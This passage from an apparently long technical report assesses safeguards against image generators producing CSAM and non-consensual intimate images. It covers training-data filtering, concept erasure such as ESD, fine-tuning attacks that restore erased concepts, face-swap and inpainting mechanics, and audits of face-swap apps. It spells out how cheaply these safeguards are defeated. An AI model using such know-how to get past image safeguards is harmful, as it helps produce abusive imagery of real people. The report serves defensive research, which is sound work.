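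A successful attack shows that a model fails the condition, but no experiment can confirm that a model meets it for every adversary, because nobody can try every request and every kind of adaptation. The measured times are therefore upper limits on the difficulty, and a more skilled adversary might need less time.

### Filtering out children

Creţu and colleagues could not use CSAM in their test, so they chose a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They removed pictures of children from the training data and left pictures of glasses, just as the recommended filter would leave adult sexual content.

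The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children. The best found 94 percent of the pictures of children in one dataset, but it also flagged 35 percent of the pictures that showed none. On the other dataset, the most accurate method would have taken too long and cost too much, so they settled for one that found 87 percent, which left hundreds of thousands of pictures of children in that dataset.

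The researchers trained image generators from scratch with and without the filter, using the same starting weights and the same order of pictures. They then fine-tuned the filtered models with LoRA on ordinary pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one GPU. In an online study, 1,135 people rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were that a picture showed a child wearing glasses, and estimated the person's age. Each rater saw 12 pictures from a single experiment, and at least three people rated every picture. A rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

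| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Pictures of children left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Queries needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Queries needed after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 more | the same |
| Loss of confidence from filtering (points) | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Loss remaining after fine-tuning (points) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
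| Increase in apparent age from filtering | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |
| Increase remaining after fine-tuning | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |

The filter had a real effect. It made raters much less confident and made the children in the pictures look more than seven years older. Fine-tuning removed most of both effects but not all. (The paper's text puts the remaining age difference at less than three years, but its own estimate for LAION-Face is 3.25.)

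However, the filter did almost nothing to meet the cost condition. Twenty years is more than 600,000 times as long as 16 minutes. The condition fails even without fine-tuning, since a dozen queries take very little time. Fine-tuning made little difference to the total time and had more effect on how closely the pictures matched the request.

The language models that O'Brien and colleagues filtered resisted fine-tuning for much longer. This is compatible with the image-model result, because the image filter left thousands of examples in the training data and the filtered models could still draw children before any fine-tuning. The adapter may therefore have strengthened a weak concept, much as Hu and colleagues observed in GPT-3, rather than added a missing one.

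Filtering had no measurable effect on personalization. Creţu and colleagues personalized the models on three child actors who became famous after the datasets were collected, which took 36 minutes per model. They used five raters from their own team, because they thought it wrong to send pictures of identifiable children to outsiders. The raters were about as confident with filtered models as with unfiltered ones that a picture showed a child in glasses and that it showed the right child. With only 30 pictures per model, the test could have missed a moderate difference. But one would expect this result, because the likeness comes from the user's own pictures.

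The filter also had side effects. The filtered LAION-Face model drew playgrounds less reliably, probably because most pictures of playgrounds in a collection of faces include children. Both filtered models made mothers look older, one by about 9 years and the other by about 12. A second filter with fewer false alarms avoided some of these problems but introduced others.

### A concept the model had never seen

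A better detector would miss fewer examples, so Creţu and colleagues also tested what would happen if a filter missed nothing. They tried to add Sprigatito, a cat-like cartoon character, to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The character first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data could not have included it, and no request to the original model produced it.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 200 pictures of Sprigatito. The adapted model could draw the character wearing glasses, although the fine-tuning pictures were meant to teach only the character. The name might have helped, because "gatito" is Spanish for "small cat", so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled into a meaningless word. With the scrambled name, adapting only the denoising network was enough to draw the character, but not to combine it reliably with glasses. When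 they adapted the text encoder too, the combination succeeded in 85 out of 100 pictures, compared with 87 out of 100 with the real name. At either rate, two queries are enough for a 95 percent chance of success.

This is the clearest evidence that an adapter can add something absent from the training data and that the model can then combine it with what it had already learned, although one of the researchers judged all the pictures. Sprigatito is also an easy case, because it has a single fixed design that resembles the many cats and cartoon animals in the training data. Adding it is closer to personalizing a model on one dog than to teaching it what dogs are. A model trained without any images of children, or of naked people, would have more to learn. That difference could matter a great deal, given how poorly the small generators that Sethi and colleagues tested did outside their training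 range.

### Whether filtering gives "no protection"

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering protects closed models only slightly and gives "no protection to open-weight models". This is fair by their measure, since fine-tuning almost eliminated the difference in queries and one successful attack is enough to fail the condition. As a broader claim, the conclusion goes beyond what the experiments showed.

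The main limitation is the use of glasses as a stand-in for CSAM. Glasses cover a small part of a face, and nearly all the pictures in the study showed faces, whereas CSAM involves bodies and poses that the study did not examine. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not be equally able to produce both. The experiments also removed only one of the two components, the pictures of children, and did not test removing sexual material, which is Black Forest Labs' approach.

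The training sets were also small compared with the billions of pictures used to train commercial generators, and the study's models produced images only 256 pixels wide. Creţu and colleagues expect larger models to be easier to misuse, because more pictures of children would slip through the same filter and the models would generalize better. The model trained on the larger of their two datasets did need fewer queries. But that dataset also consisted entirely of pictures with faces, and its filter missed twice the share of children, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

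The remaining age difference also offers weak protection. Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by whether the output would be useful to a perpetrator, and they list age among the things perpetrators care about. By that standard, a model that still draws people about three years too old has not fully recovered. However, this result came from a single 16-minute attempt, and longer fine-tuning might well remove the remaining difference.

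The value of a small obstacle depends on who faces it. Kamachee and colleagues argue that extra work deters many casual users, while Creţu and colleagues point out that people who seek CSAM already break the law and use sophisticated means to obtain it. Filtering could therefore reduce casual misuse without stopping determined offenders, but this benefit shrinks once someone else has made the adapter.

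### Making adaptation slower

Some researchers try to raise t₁ directly. *GIFT* (2025) "immunizes" an image model so that later fine-tuning on harmful concepts works badly while the model keeps its other abilities. In tests that included LoRA and DreamBooth, it resisted malicious fine-tuning better than two earlier methods. *Coffee* (2025) instead adds a penalty during fine-tuning that discourages the model from learning concepts on a list. This could help a user whose pictures contain something unwanted by accident. It fails when most of the pictures show the unwanted concept, and someone who wants that concept can leave the penalty out.

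Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, measured how long a safeguard of this kind can last. Their safeguard makes the model garble its edits of any picture to which the owner has added an almost invisible pattern. An attacker could remove the ordinary version of the safeguard by fine-tuning the model for one pass over 73 paintings. When Kang and colleagues trained the model against long simulated attacks, the protection survived all 20 passes they tried. However, the model also reproduced ordinary pictures less faithfully, with about three times the squared error of the less resistant version. They call the gain "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security", and they did not test an attack designed to defeat the new defence.

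Sharing would weaken even a much longer delay. The cost condition counts t₁ in full for each adversary, but only the first person has to spend that time. If a defence raised t₁ to a year of computing and the resulting adapter reached 10,000 people, the average would be about 53 minutes per person, and everyone except the adapter's maker would spend only the time it takes to download a small file.

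## Refusal tuning and concept erasure after further training

Filtering keeps a model from seeing examples of something. Refusal tuning starts from a model that may have seen plenty of examples, and it changes when the model uses what it learned. For a language model, the chance of a harmful answer is a product of two factors:

p(harmful answer | request) = p(model complies | request) × p(answer is usable | model complies)

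Refusal tuning makes a model less willing to answer harmful requests but can leave its knowledge intact. Restoring compliance should then take much less training than teaching the model a new subject. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that merging an adapter into one small language model cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from 98–99 percent to 9–10 percent.

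Image generators mostly do not refuse in words, so developers use other tuning methods to prevent harmful output. In preference tuning, the model trains on pairs of pictures made from the same prompt and becomes more likely to produce the one that raters preferred. If raters always prefer the harmless picture, the model learns to answer an unsafe prompt with something harmless. Concept erasure aims to remove a named concept, such as nudity or a painter's style. The tests in this section all concern concept erasure, but the same doubt applies to preference tuning, because it also rewards a different output without any check on what the network can still represent.

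*TEA* (2026) divides erasure methods into those that retrain the model, aiming to suppress a concept permanently, and those that need no training. Some training-free methods calculate a change to the weights directly. Others steer the latent during image generation. This steering is part of the pipeline's code, so it protects an open model only if the user chooses to run it.

### How Erased Stable Diffusion redirects a concept

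Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, dates from 2023. Many later methods reuse its objective, according to Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?* ESD starts with two copies of the denoising network. One copy, ε\*, stays frozen, and the other, ε, learns. For a concept c, such as "Van Gogh", training minimizes the average of

‖ε(z, t, c) − target‖², where target = ε\*(z, t, ∅) − η[ε\*(z, t, c) − ε\*(z, t, ∅)]

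As before, z is a noisy latent, t is the current step and ∅ is an empty prompt. The first term of the target is the frozen copy's noise estimate with no prompt. The bracket is how much the concept's name changes that estimate, and this change normally draws the picture towards the concept. The minus sign reverses the change, and η sets the strength of the reversed change. If η were 0, the model would learn to treat "Van Gogh" as an empty prompt. At η = 1, the name pushes the estimate away from the concept as strongly as it used to pull it closer.

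The target is the guidance formula from the start of this report with the guidance scale w replaced by −η. Guidance then amplifies the reversal. Call the bracket d, and suppose that training succeeds and leaves the estimate for an empty prompt unchanged. When a user asks for the concept, the program computes

ε\*(z, t, ∅) + w[ε(z, t, c) − ε\*(z, t, ∅)] = ε\*(z, t, ∅) − wηd

With w = 7.5 and η = 1, the request now repels the picture from the concept with 7.5 times the strength of d.

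This objective only compares outputs for the concept's own label, so it does not directly constrain the network's internal workings or what it can do with other prompts. A network that has learned to output −d may well still compute d and flip its sign, in which case everything that supported the concept is still there. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a similar problem with most erasure methods. They change how text steers the image, but researchers have recovered erased concepts with methods that use no text.

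Removing everything that supports a concept also has a drawback, because other concepts need some of it. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then prompted the model for the styles of five other artists, including Monet and Munch. A classifier failed to find the requested style in 6.2 percent of the original model's pictures and in 37 percent of those made after erasure with ESD. Deeper erasure might well do more damage of this kind.

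### Bringing back churches and French horns

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether erased concepts are really gone. Let X be the set of pictures that show the concept and C the prompts that the erasure method targets. Erasure typically aims for

p(x ∈ X | c; θ) = 0 for every c in C

Liu and Zhang say that a method has not removed the concept if a small change to the weights, δ, makes p(x ∈ X | c′; θ + δ) greater than zero for some prompt c′. The size of δ matters, but they do not say how small it has to be.

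Liu and Zhang applied two erasure methods, ESD and Unified Concept Editing (UCE), to Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE calculates a one-off change to the layers that feed the prompt into the denoising network. The concepts were ten ordinary objects, including a church, a garbage truck and a French horn, and the styles of five painters. Liu and Zhang then briefly fine-tuned the erased models, either by reversing the ESD objective or with DreamBooth, a personalization method that learns from a few pictures of a subject. They used an image classifier to measure how often the requested object was recognizable.

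| | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After fine-tuning with the reversed objective | 76.7% | 48.8% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |

On average, the reversed objective undid ESD completely. The other recoveries were partial and uneven. After UCE, the French horn returned in 99 percent of pictures, but the tench, a freshwater fish, returned in only 4.5 percent. UCE had barely erased the golf ball, which the classifier still recognized 68.5 percent of the time. DreamBooth then reduced that rate to 15 percent.

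For the painters, Liu and Zhang measured how well each picture matched a description of the style. ESD lowered the average score from 0.219 to 0.093, and the reversed objective brought it back to 0.217. DreamBooth raised it to 0.666, about three times the original model's score. That seems too high to be a recovery, and the model may have been copying its training pictures.

Every timed run took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. But the timing test used the cassette player, which even the original model drew recognizably in only 6.75 percent of pictures, so the test is weak evidence of how long a full recovery takes.

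Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure mostly suppresses concepts and leaves them dormant. The DreamBooth results alone cannot establish this, because the training pictures show the object the model is supposed to have forgotten. The experiment with the cartoon character Sprigatito showed that an adapter can teach a model something it has never seen. To tell a dormant concept from a newly learned one, the researchers would need to give the same training to a model that had never learned the concept and compare how quickly each model comes to produce it.

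The reversed objective strengthens a signal from a model instead of supplying photographs, which seems like better evidence if the signal comes from the erased model. The text describes it that way, but the published formula seems to take the signal from the original model. If the formula is right, the training again supplied the concept from outside.

Which explanation is right matters a good deal to a developer, but not to someone who wants the concept back. If the concept was dormant, a more thorough erasure method could make it harder to recover. If the model learned it again, even perfect erasure would not have kept the concept from returning.

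### Van Gogh's style and the method that held out

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on more methods. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which six methods had erased Van Gogh's style, and trained a LoRA adapter on each for 100 steps. The original model had generated 2,000 training pictures in the style, but each run used at most 100 of them. They measured the erasure rate, the share of pictures for which a classifier did not rank Van Gogh among the ten most likely artists.

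Before further training, the six methods' erasure rates ranged from 43.5 percent for UCE to 99 percent for CeFlune, the researchers' own method. After 100 steps, CeFlune's rate had fallen to 0, and the rates for ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune had fallen to between 1.5 and 18.5 percent. AdvUnlearn's rate had fallen only from 92 to 72.5 percent.

CeFlune, the method that the adapter undid most completely, had resisted other attacks best. Li and colleagues had also tried five ways of recovering erased concepts through a model's inputs, without changing its weights. These attacks succeeded 23.7 percent of the time on average against CeFlune, the lowest rate among the nine methods, and 52.7 percent of the time against ESD. Resistance to input attacks evidently does not predict resistance to training, and a developer who tested only input attacks would have picked CeFlune.

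Li and colleagues do not explain why AdvUnlearn resisted fine-tuning. The reason may be that it trains the model on prompts designed to bring the erased concept back. If that makes the erasure more thorough, the benefit might extend to fine-tuning. The training is slow, taking 53 hours to erase the concept "parachute", compared with about three and a half for ESD.

The other possible explanation is where AdvUnlearn changes the model. Liu and Zhang class it among the methods that change the text encoder, whereas ESD and UCE change the denoising network. The adapters in the Van Gogh test altered only the denoising network's attention layers. They could therefore overwrite a change made in that network, but an altered text encoder would keep turning the words "Van Gogh" into altered numbers during both training and testing. In that case, the 72.5 percent reflects a mismatch between this defence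 and this adapter, and it might not hold for an adapter that also alters the text encoder.

I think the location is at least as likely an explanation as the training, because CeFlune also resisted hostile inputs and then failed. Applying the same adversarial training to the denoising network, or extending the adapter to the text encoder, could distinguish between the two explanations.

Even 72.5 percent is modest protection for a model that people can query freely. The style appeared in 27.5 percent of pictures, so by the formula that Creţu, Kireev and colleagues use, ten tries give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Before the adapter was added, reaching that chance would have taken 36 tries. Both counts assume that every try has the same chance of success.

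In most of these experiments the original model is public, so anyone who wants the erased concept could use that model. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses further training to restore erased concepts, including art styles, in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer FLUX.1-dev, also assumes access to the unerased model. Erasure makes more sense when a developer publishes only the erased version, because an adversary must then find examples of the concept elsewhere. This is trivial for a famous painter's style and harder for something rare.

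### Training a model to resist relearning

Some methods try to make later fine-tuning fail. *GIFT* alternates between two kinds of training step. One kind uses ordinary pictures and the usual denoising objective, so that the model keeps its general abilities. The other uses pictures of the unwanted concept and changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. It minimizes the average of

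−‖ε(z, t, c) − n‖² + β Σⱼ ‖hⱼ − rⱼ‖²

Here n is the noise the program added to the picture. Because of the minus sign, the first term rewards the model for estimating that noise badly. In the second term, hⱼ is the output of layer j, and rⱼ is random noise with the same mean and variance. This term pushes these outputs towards noise for the unwanted concept, and β sets its weight.

The second term addresses the weakness of ESD's objective. Write I(x; h) for the information about an unwanted picture x in one of the network's internal layers, and I(x; y) for the information in its output. Information can only be lost on the way through the network, so

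I(x; h) ≥ I(x; y)

Removing a concept from a model's internal layers would also remove it from the output, but a bad output does not show that those layers have lost the concept. Whatever they retain can help later training restore it.

The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and explicit images. For Van Gogh's style, they fine-tuned each protected model on 20 pictures and prompted it for a painting of a cat. The ESD model could produce one in the style by step 100, much as in Li and colleagues' test. The *GIFT* model produced only noise until about step 600, then began to reproduce its training pictures but still did not produce a cat in the style. An older method, IMMA, blocked relearning more completely but also damaged the model's ability to draw and learn harmless things.

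For explicit images, the researchers show sample pictures after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps but give no success rate. The model still fails to produce explicit images at 2,500 steps, but the published examples stop there, so nobody knows where the protection ends. The researchers also protected each model against only one concept at a time, and they say the method does not guarantee full immunity.

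After another 1,000 steps of training on a harmless prompt, the protected model was better at ordinary pictures and also resisted explicit ones more strongly, which is unexplained. But harmless training made the filtered models in *No Safe Dose* less safe, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which an erased concept returned after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures.

### What surviving 2,500 steps can prove

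The figure of 2,500 steps comes from one dataset and one training method. As with the cost condition that Creţu, Kireev and colleagues proposed, surviving one attack does not show that a defence would survive every attack. An adversary can choose the data and method that require the least work, and another combination might succeed in 50 steps.

The amount of work in a step also varies. A step can use one picture or hundreds, and it can change the weights slightly or a lot. A hundred steps of the main training in *No Safe Dose* used 25,600 pictures, counting repeats, while a hundred steps in the Van Gogh test used 100. Hours of computing would be easier to compare across studies, though they also depend on the hardware.

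The training data may matter most. Twenty pictures are enough for DreamBooth to learn one subject, but they show little of how a whole style or category varies. In the *GIFT* experiments, even the ESD model quickly regained Van Gogh's style, then deteriorated as it overfitted the 20 pictures. Some of the apparent resistance after thousands of steps could therefore come from the small training set. Repeating the test with thousands of varied pictures would show how much comes from the defence.

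Step counts are still useful for comparing defences under identical conditions. The *GIFT* and ESD models were further trained on the same 20 pictures in Van Gogh's style, so the gap between 100 steps and 600 is evidence that one is harder to undo than the other, at least with that training.

A better baseline would be a model that was never trained on the concept. If an erased model relearns the concept no faster than that model learns it, erasure has worked as well as perfect data filtering could. Filtering can be quite effective. The language models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted learning the removed material for thousands of training steps. *GIFT* aims to go further by making the model worse at learning the concept than a model that simply lacks it. Nobody has shown that this can last against an adversary who is free to choose the data, method and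 duration of training.

### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are years old. Li and colleagues list 23 erasure methods. Researchers had tried or adapted 20 of them for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, but only six for FLUX and two for Stable Diffusion 3. These newer models use transformers and rectified flow, and some of the layers that older methods edit do not exist in the same form.

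Li and colleagues adapted several older methods to Stable Diffusion 3. Averaged over six concepts, UCE had an erasure rate of 35.1 percent, hardly more than the unaltered model's 31.4 percent. The unaltered model's rate is above zero because it sometimes fails to draw what a prompt requests, or the classifier misses it. ConceptPrune reached 97.8 percent but ruined the model's ordinary pictures. SalUn reached 92.8 percent without any measured loss of this kind, so age alone does not rule a method out. Li and colleagues made the adaptations themselves, and the methods' original developers might have done better.

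Fast image generators pose a further difficulty. Many current generators are distilled, which means that a fast "student" model learns to imitate a slower "teacher" and needs only one to four denoising steps per picture. Ziv and Sharif applied three erasure methods, including EraseAnything, a method designed for newer models, to two teacher-student pairs. They then used 1,000 prompts for sexual images and counted the pictures in which a detector found explicit nudity.

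| Model | No erasure | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3% | 8.2% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.3% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 22.5% |
| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 25.6% | 5.7% | 8.2% | 21.1% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 32.8% | 8.4% | 16.3% | 27.8% |

The students were less safe than their teachers both before and after erasure. A second detector flagged many more images throughout, for example 38.9 percent instead of 8.2 percent for the Stable Diffusion 3.5 teacher after ESD, but it also flagged more images from the student than from the teacher in each pair.

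Ziv and Sharif trace part of the problem to the bracketed term in ESD's objective, which is the difference that the concept's name makes to the model's output. A student usually learns to imitate its teacher's guided output, so the effect of guidance is built into the student's weights and distorts this difference. Ziv and Sharif compared the direction of the difference in fast and slow models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.30 for the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pair and only 0.07 between the fast model FLUX Schnell and the slower FLUX Dev. ESD therefore pushes a fast model away from something other than the concept as the slow model represents it. The FLUX comparison is less exact because Schnell's developer has not disclosed its teacher.

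The paper's own method, DICE, adjusts the objective for fast models. It cut the rate of detected nudity for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to 3.2 percent. When each prompt was tried five times, the detector found nudity at least once for 12.3 percent of prompts.

Ziv and Sharif also tried to undo erasure in the fast models with ReFlux, an attack that trains a LoRA adapter, but it did not meaningfully raise the unsafe rates. They suspect that it failed for the same reasons as older erasure methods, since its objective is roughly the inverse of theirs. Objectives of this kind may therefore work poorly in fast models, whether they are used to erase concepts or to restore them. Ordinary fine-tuning on pictures does not rely on the distorted difference, so the failure of ReFlux is weak evidence about whether it would work.

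## Face swapping and image editing that supply a real person's likeness at run time

Face-swap modules, inpainting models and reference-image modules take a person's likeness from a photograph each time they run, and a single photograph can be enough. Unlike a personalized adapter, they don't have to be trained on that person's appearance first.

### How a face-swap module works

Early face-swapping software handled one pair of people at a time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* that the original deepfake method trained one encoder on both faces and a separate decoder for each person. To put Ann's face on a picture of Ben, the program encoded Ben's picture and decoded it with Ann's decoder. The encoder captured what the two faces had in common, such as pose, and the decoder supplied Ann's features. Anyone who wanted a different face had to collect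 more pictures and train again.

Newer modules work on people who were not in their training data. *FaceShifter* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2019) describes one that takes the identity from a source picture, s, and everything else from a target picture, t. A face-recognition network converts s into a vector, v(s). The encoders in *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) produce vectors of 512 numbers. Two photographs of the same person should give vectors that point in nearly the same direction, even if the lighting and expression differ.

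A second network extracts the pose, expression, lighting and background from t. It stores them as grids at several resolutions, because a single vector would lose too much spatial detail. The generator then combines the two kinds of information, layer by layer:

h = (1 − M) ⊙ A + M ⊙ I

A is calculated from the target's attributes and I from the source's identity, while ⊙ multiplies values at matching positions. M is a grid of values between 0 and 1 that the generator computes. Its values should be high around the eyes and mouth, which distinguish one person from another, and low in the background.

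During training, one penalty is 1 − cos(v(y), v(s)), where y is the finished picture. It is zero when the recognition network gives y and s vectors that point in the same direction. Other penalties keep y realistic and close to the target in pose and lighting. None of this depends on a particular person, so the module, trained on three collections of face pictures, works on new pairs of faces. According to *ID-Eraser* (2026), most modern face swappers also extract an identity and inject it into the target.

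### Inpainting and reference images

Inpainting can keep the face and replace something else. The user marks a region R of a picture x, and the model fills it to suit the surroundings and usually a text prompt:

y = (1 − R) ⊙ x + R ⊙ g(x outside R, prompt)

R is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and g is the generated content. Photo editors use this operation to remove a passer-by from a holiday picture. If the face lies outside the region, the person remains recognizable without any identity vector.

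Face-swapping and image-editing techniques overlap, since some recent face swappers treat the face as the region to fill and use an identity vector to control what goes there.

A reference-image module gives the base model a person's identity while the model generates a whole new picture. In the notation used earlier, the network's noise estimate changes from ε(z, t, c) to ε(z, t, c, v), where t is the step number and the vector v guides the picture alongside the encoded prompt c. Developers train the module once, on many people, and users can then apply it to someone new. The survey of face swapping describes a plug-in of this kind that leaves the denoising network's weights unchanged.

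### A neighbour in a spacesuit

Suppose someone wants a birthday card that shows their neighbour as an astronaut, and has a snapshot of the neighbour and a space agency's portrait of an astronaut in a suit. The face-swap module returns the portrait with the neighbour's face, at the same angle and in the same light. *FaceShifter* adds a stage for objects and reflections that cover part of the face, such as a glint on a visor. This stage runs the portrait through the module as both source and target, then uses the difference between the output and the original to restore lost details.

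The card would look much the same even if every developer involved had removed all pictures of astronauts from their training data, because the spacesuit comes from the agency's photograph. Removing every picture of the neighbour would not help either. Erasing the concept "astronaut" would also make no difference, since nobody has asked a model to draw one.

It would be hard to train a face-swapping module to refuse harmful edits. *FaceShifter* crops each picture to the face and a little of the background, so most of the rest of the picture never enters the network. A module like this cannot classify the kind of picture it is editing. A separate safety checker could do so if it were run on the complete picture before or after the swap.

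The limits that Sethi and colleagues found in combining attributes do not apply to face swapping. To show a neighbour in a spacesuit, a face swapper replaces the face in a picture that already contains the suit, the pose and the light.

If the user replaces the astronaut's portrait with a lawful nude photograph of a consenting adult, the module performs the same calculation. The result is NCII if the person in the source picture has not consented, and the person in the target picture may not have agreed to this use either. The harm depends on the pair of pictures and on consent, which neither picture shows. Both training sets could be free of forbidden examples. Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that a database for filtering known NCII is harder to build than one for known CSAM, because a picture of an adult does not show whether that adult consented.

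A cautious developer can rely only on controls outside the training data. *ALADDIN* (2026) presents a module that swaps a face in a single generation step, and acknowledges that this speed makes misuse at scale easier. The paper describes an openly released classifier that recognizes the module's output, and a plan to give the weights only to researchers who accept terms against impersonation, fraud and non-consensual content. But the code is public, so someone with enough face pictures and computing power could probably train a similar module.

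### What the base model still has to draw

The routes differ in how much they ask of the base model.

| Route | Source of the likeness | What the base model must draw |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping a face onto an existing picture | Identity vector | Nothing |
| Swapping a face onto a generated picture | Identity vector | The scene, with any face |
| Inpainting around a face | The original pixels | The new region |
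| Reference-image module | Identity vector | The whole picture |

Filtering has no effect on the first of these routes, but it should have some effect on the others if the base model has to draw the filtered material. Ding and Suresh cite a study of an early undressing program that was trained only on pictures of women and could not produce similar pictures of men. This fits the view that a model needs relevant examples to fill the edited region, although one old program is limited evidence about large modern models.

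A partial image can also lead a model to draw something that it will not draw from a prompt. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), researchers hid a region of pictures that showed an erased concept and had models that had undergone erasure fill it in. The results varied, and two of the erasure methods left models that produced little or nothing meaningful. In another test, the original model began a picture and the erased model finished it. Van Gogh's style, erased with UCE, returned even when the original model had completed only 5 of the 50 steps. Mai and colleagues cite this work as a warning that testing each operation separately can miss what several operations do together.

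Those models had learned the concept before it was erased. A model trained without any nudity should have less to recover, because the surrounding pixels can supply the pose, skin tone and lighting but not the anatomy. I know of no published inpainting test that compares filtered and unfiltered models on this. Such a test would still leave a practical gap, because inpainting accepts any ordinary picture. A user can generate a clothed figure with a carefully filtered model and edit it with an older, unfiltered one.

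It is hard to measure how often people use each route. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from an anonymous forum in early 2026 and identified 15,902 sexual images as AI-generated. Of these, 2,363 (15 percent) were real photographs with only part of the picture, such as the clothing, altered. The researchers classed the rest as fully synthetic scenes. Their method probably missed many face swaps because neither of its detectors was designed to find a new face on a real photograph. One detected fully generated images, and the other was trained on undressing edits.

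The same study found that 55.8 percent of the sexual images and videos depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. Some of the increase may be due to the choice of site, since one site in the earlier research accepted only celebrities. But one would expect such a shift when a tool needs a single photograph instead of a large collection.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces a broader shift from small face-swap models by independent programmers to large general-purpose generators. If people now rely more on generation and inpainting, what the base model learned in training matters more than it did when most tools pasted a face onto an existing picture. Filtering training data may therefore help more than the early history of face swapping suggests, unless users simply choose an unfiltered model.

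### Face-swap software without a nudity filter

Ding and Suresh describe a collection of open face-swap models and nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people without technical skills make NCII within minutes. The count is rough and somewhat old, since elsewhere they put it at over 200 and cite sources from 2022 and 2023. The underlying models are small by current standards. The web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion is 28,000 times as large as the curated image sets that Ding and Suresh compare it with.

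They argue that official guidance on synthetic images mostly suits large commercial generators. Blocking keywords and testing with hostile prompts both depend on the user typing a prompt, but these programs need only a photograph. Some of their developers also intended them for abuse, so advice about preventing misuse is of little use in those cases.

Ordinary face-swap apps are a different case, because their developers advertise them for jokes and entertainment. Mai and colleagues report that 70 percent of face-swap services had no technical safeguard against nude images, a figure from *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026). Daffalla, Chao and Zeng found 420 apps by searching Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap", then excluded 265, mostly because the app had disappeared, did not work or did not let users supply both pictures.

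The researchers tested the remaining 155 by hand. Each test combined a clothed person's face with a nude body, and all the pictures were AI-generated. The four pairs of pictures showed a light-skinned woman, a light-skinned man, a dark-skinned woman and a dark-skinned man.

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 | 41 | 109 |
| Blocked some | 7 | 9 | 16 |
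| Blocked all four | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

The 70 percent refers to the 109 apps that allowed all four swaps. Only 30 of the remaining apps, or 19 percent of the total, blocked all four. The other 16 blocked some swaps, with eight failing only on pictures of people with dark skin and three only on pictures of people with light skin. These numbers are too small to settle whether the filters are biased, but nudity detectors have shown such differences before.

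The audit measured the filters around the face-swap modules. In Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, Zeng explains that the underlying models were not designed to avoid this use, and that neither the app developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. Yet of the 98 apps whose privacy policies mentioned face data, 81 processed it on remote servers, where the operator could have checked the pictures.

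Users would have had trouble telling the safe apps from the others. No app's store description mentioned making nude images, and Daffalla and colleagues found no significant link between the test results and an app's popularity or terms of service. Apps in Google's store did better on the tests than those in Apple's. The researchers suggest this may be because Google requires apps with generative AI to block restricted content, while Apple had no equivalent rule.

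The percentage applies only to apps that anyone could find with one search term and that swapped faces between two still pictures. It does not cover video swaps or software that people download and run themselves. The researchers did not try to trick the filters, so the 30 safe apps might still fail against a determined user. Some apps may also treat AI-generated pictures differently from real ones, which could have shifted the results in either direction.

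### Protecting the photograph

Another approach is for people to protect their own photographs before they post them. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, δ, that is too small for people to notice but large enough to disrupt a neural network. Against face swapping, the aim is to choose δ so that

v(x + δ) is far from v(x), with every |δᵢ| ≤ η

The limit η keeps the change to each pixel value small. The module then receives the wrong identity and renders someone who does not look like the person in the photograph. *NullSwap* (2025) and *FaceSwapGuard* (2025) try to conceal identity from face swappers. *FaceSwapGuard* reports success even when the defender has no access to the attacker's model.

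This defence does not work against inpainting. An inpainting program that replaces the body does not need to calculate v. It leaves the face and its invisible perturbation unchanged, so people can still recognize the face. A defence against inpainting has to make the model fill the marked region badly, for instance by disrupting how the model encodes the surrounding picture.

Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested in *BODYBENCH* whether four such defences prevent a model from removing a person's clothing. Earlier tests had mostly used harmless edits, such as changing the background. Using real photographs would have been unethical, so the researchers generated 648 pictures of clothed adults, with equal numbers of women and men, 27 nationalities and four settings. For each picture they prepared 11 masks, which mark the region to replace. The masks covered the body, the face, the surroundings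 and various combinations of these, and some were slightly enlarged. The attacks used the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The main measure is

DefenseScore = 1 − (N + E)/2

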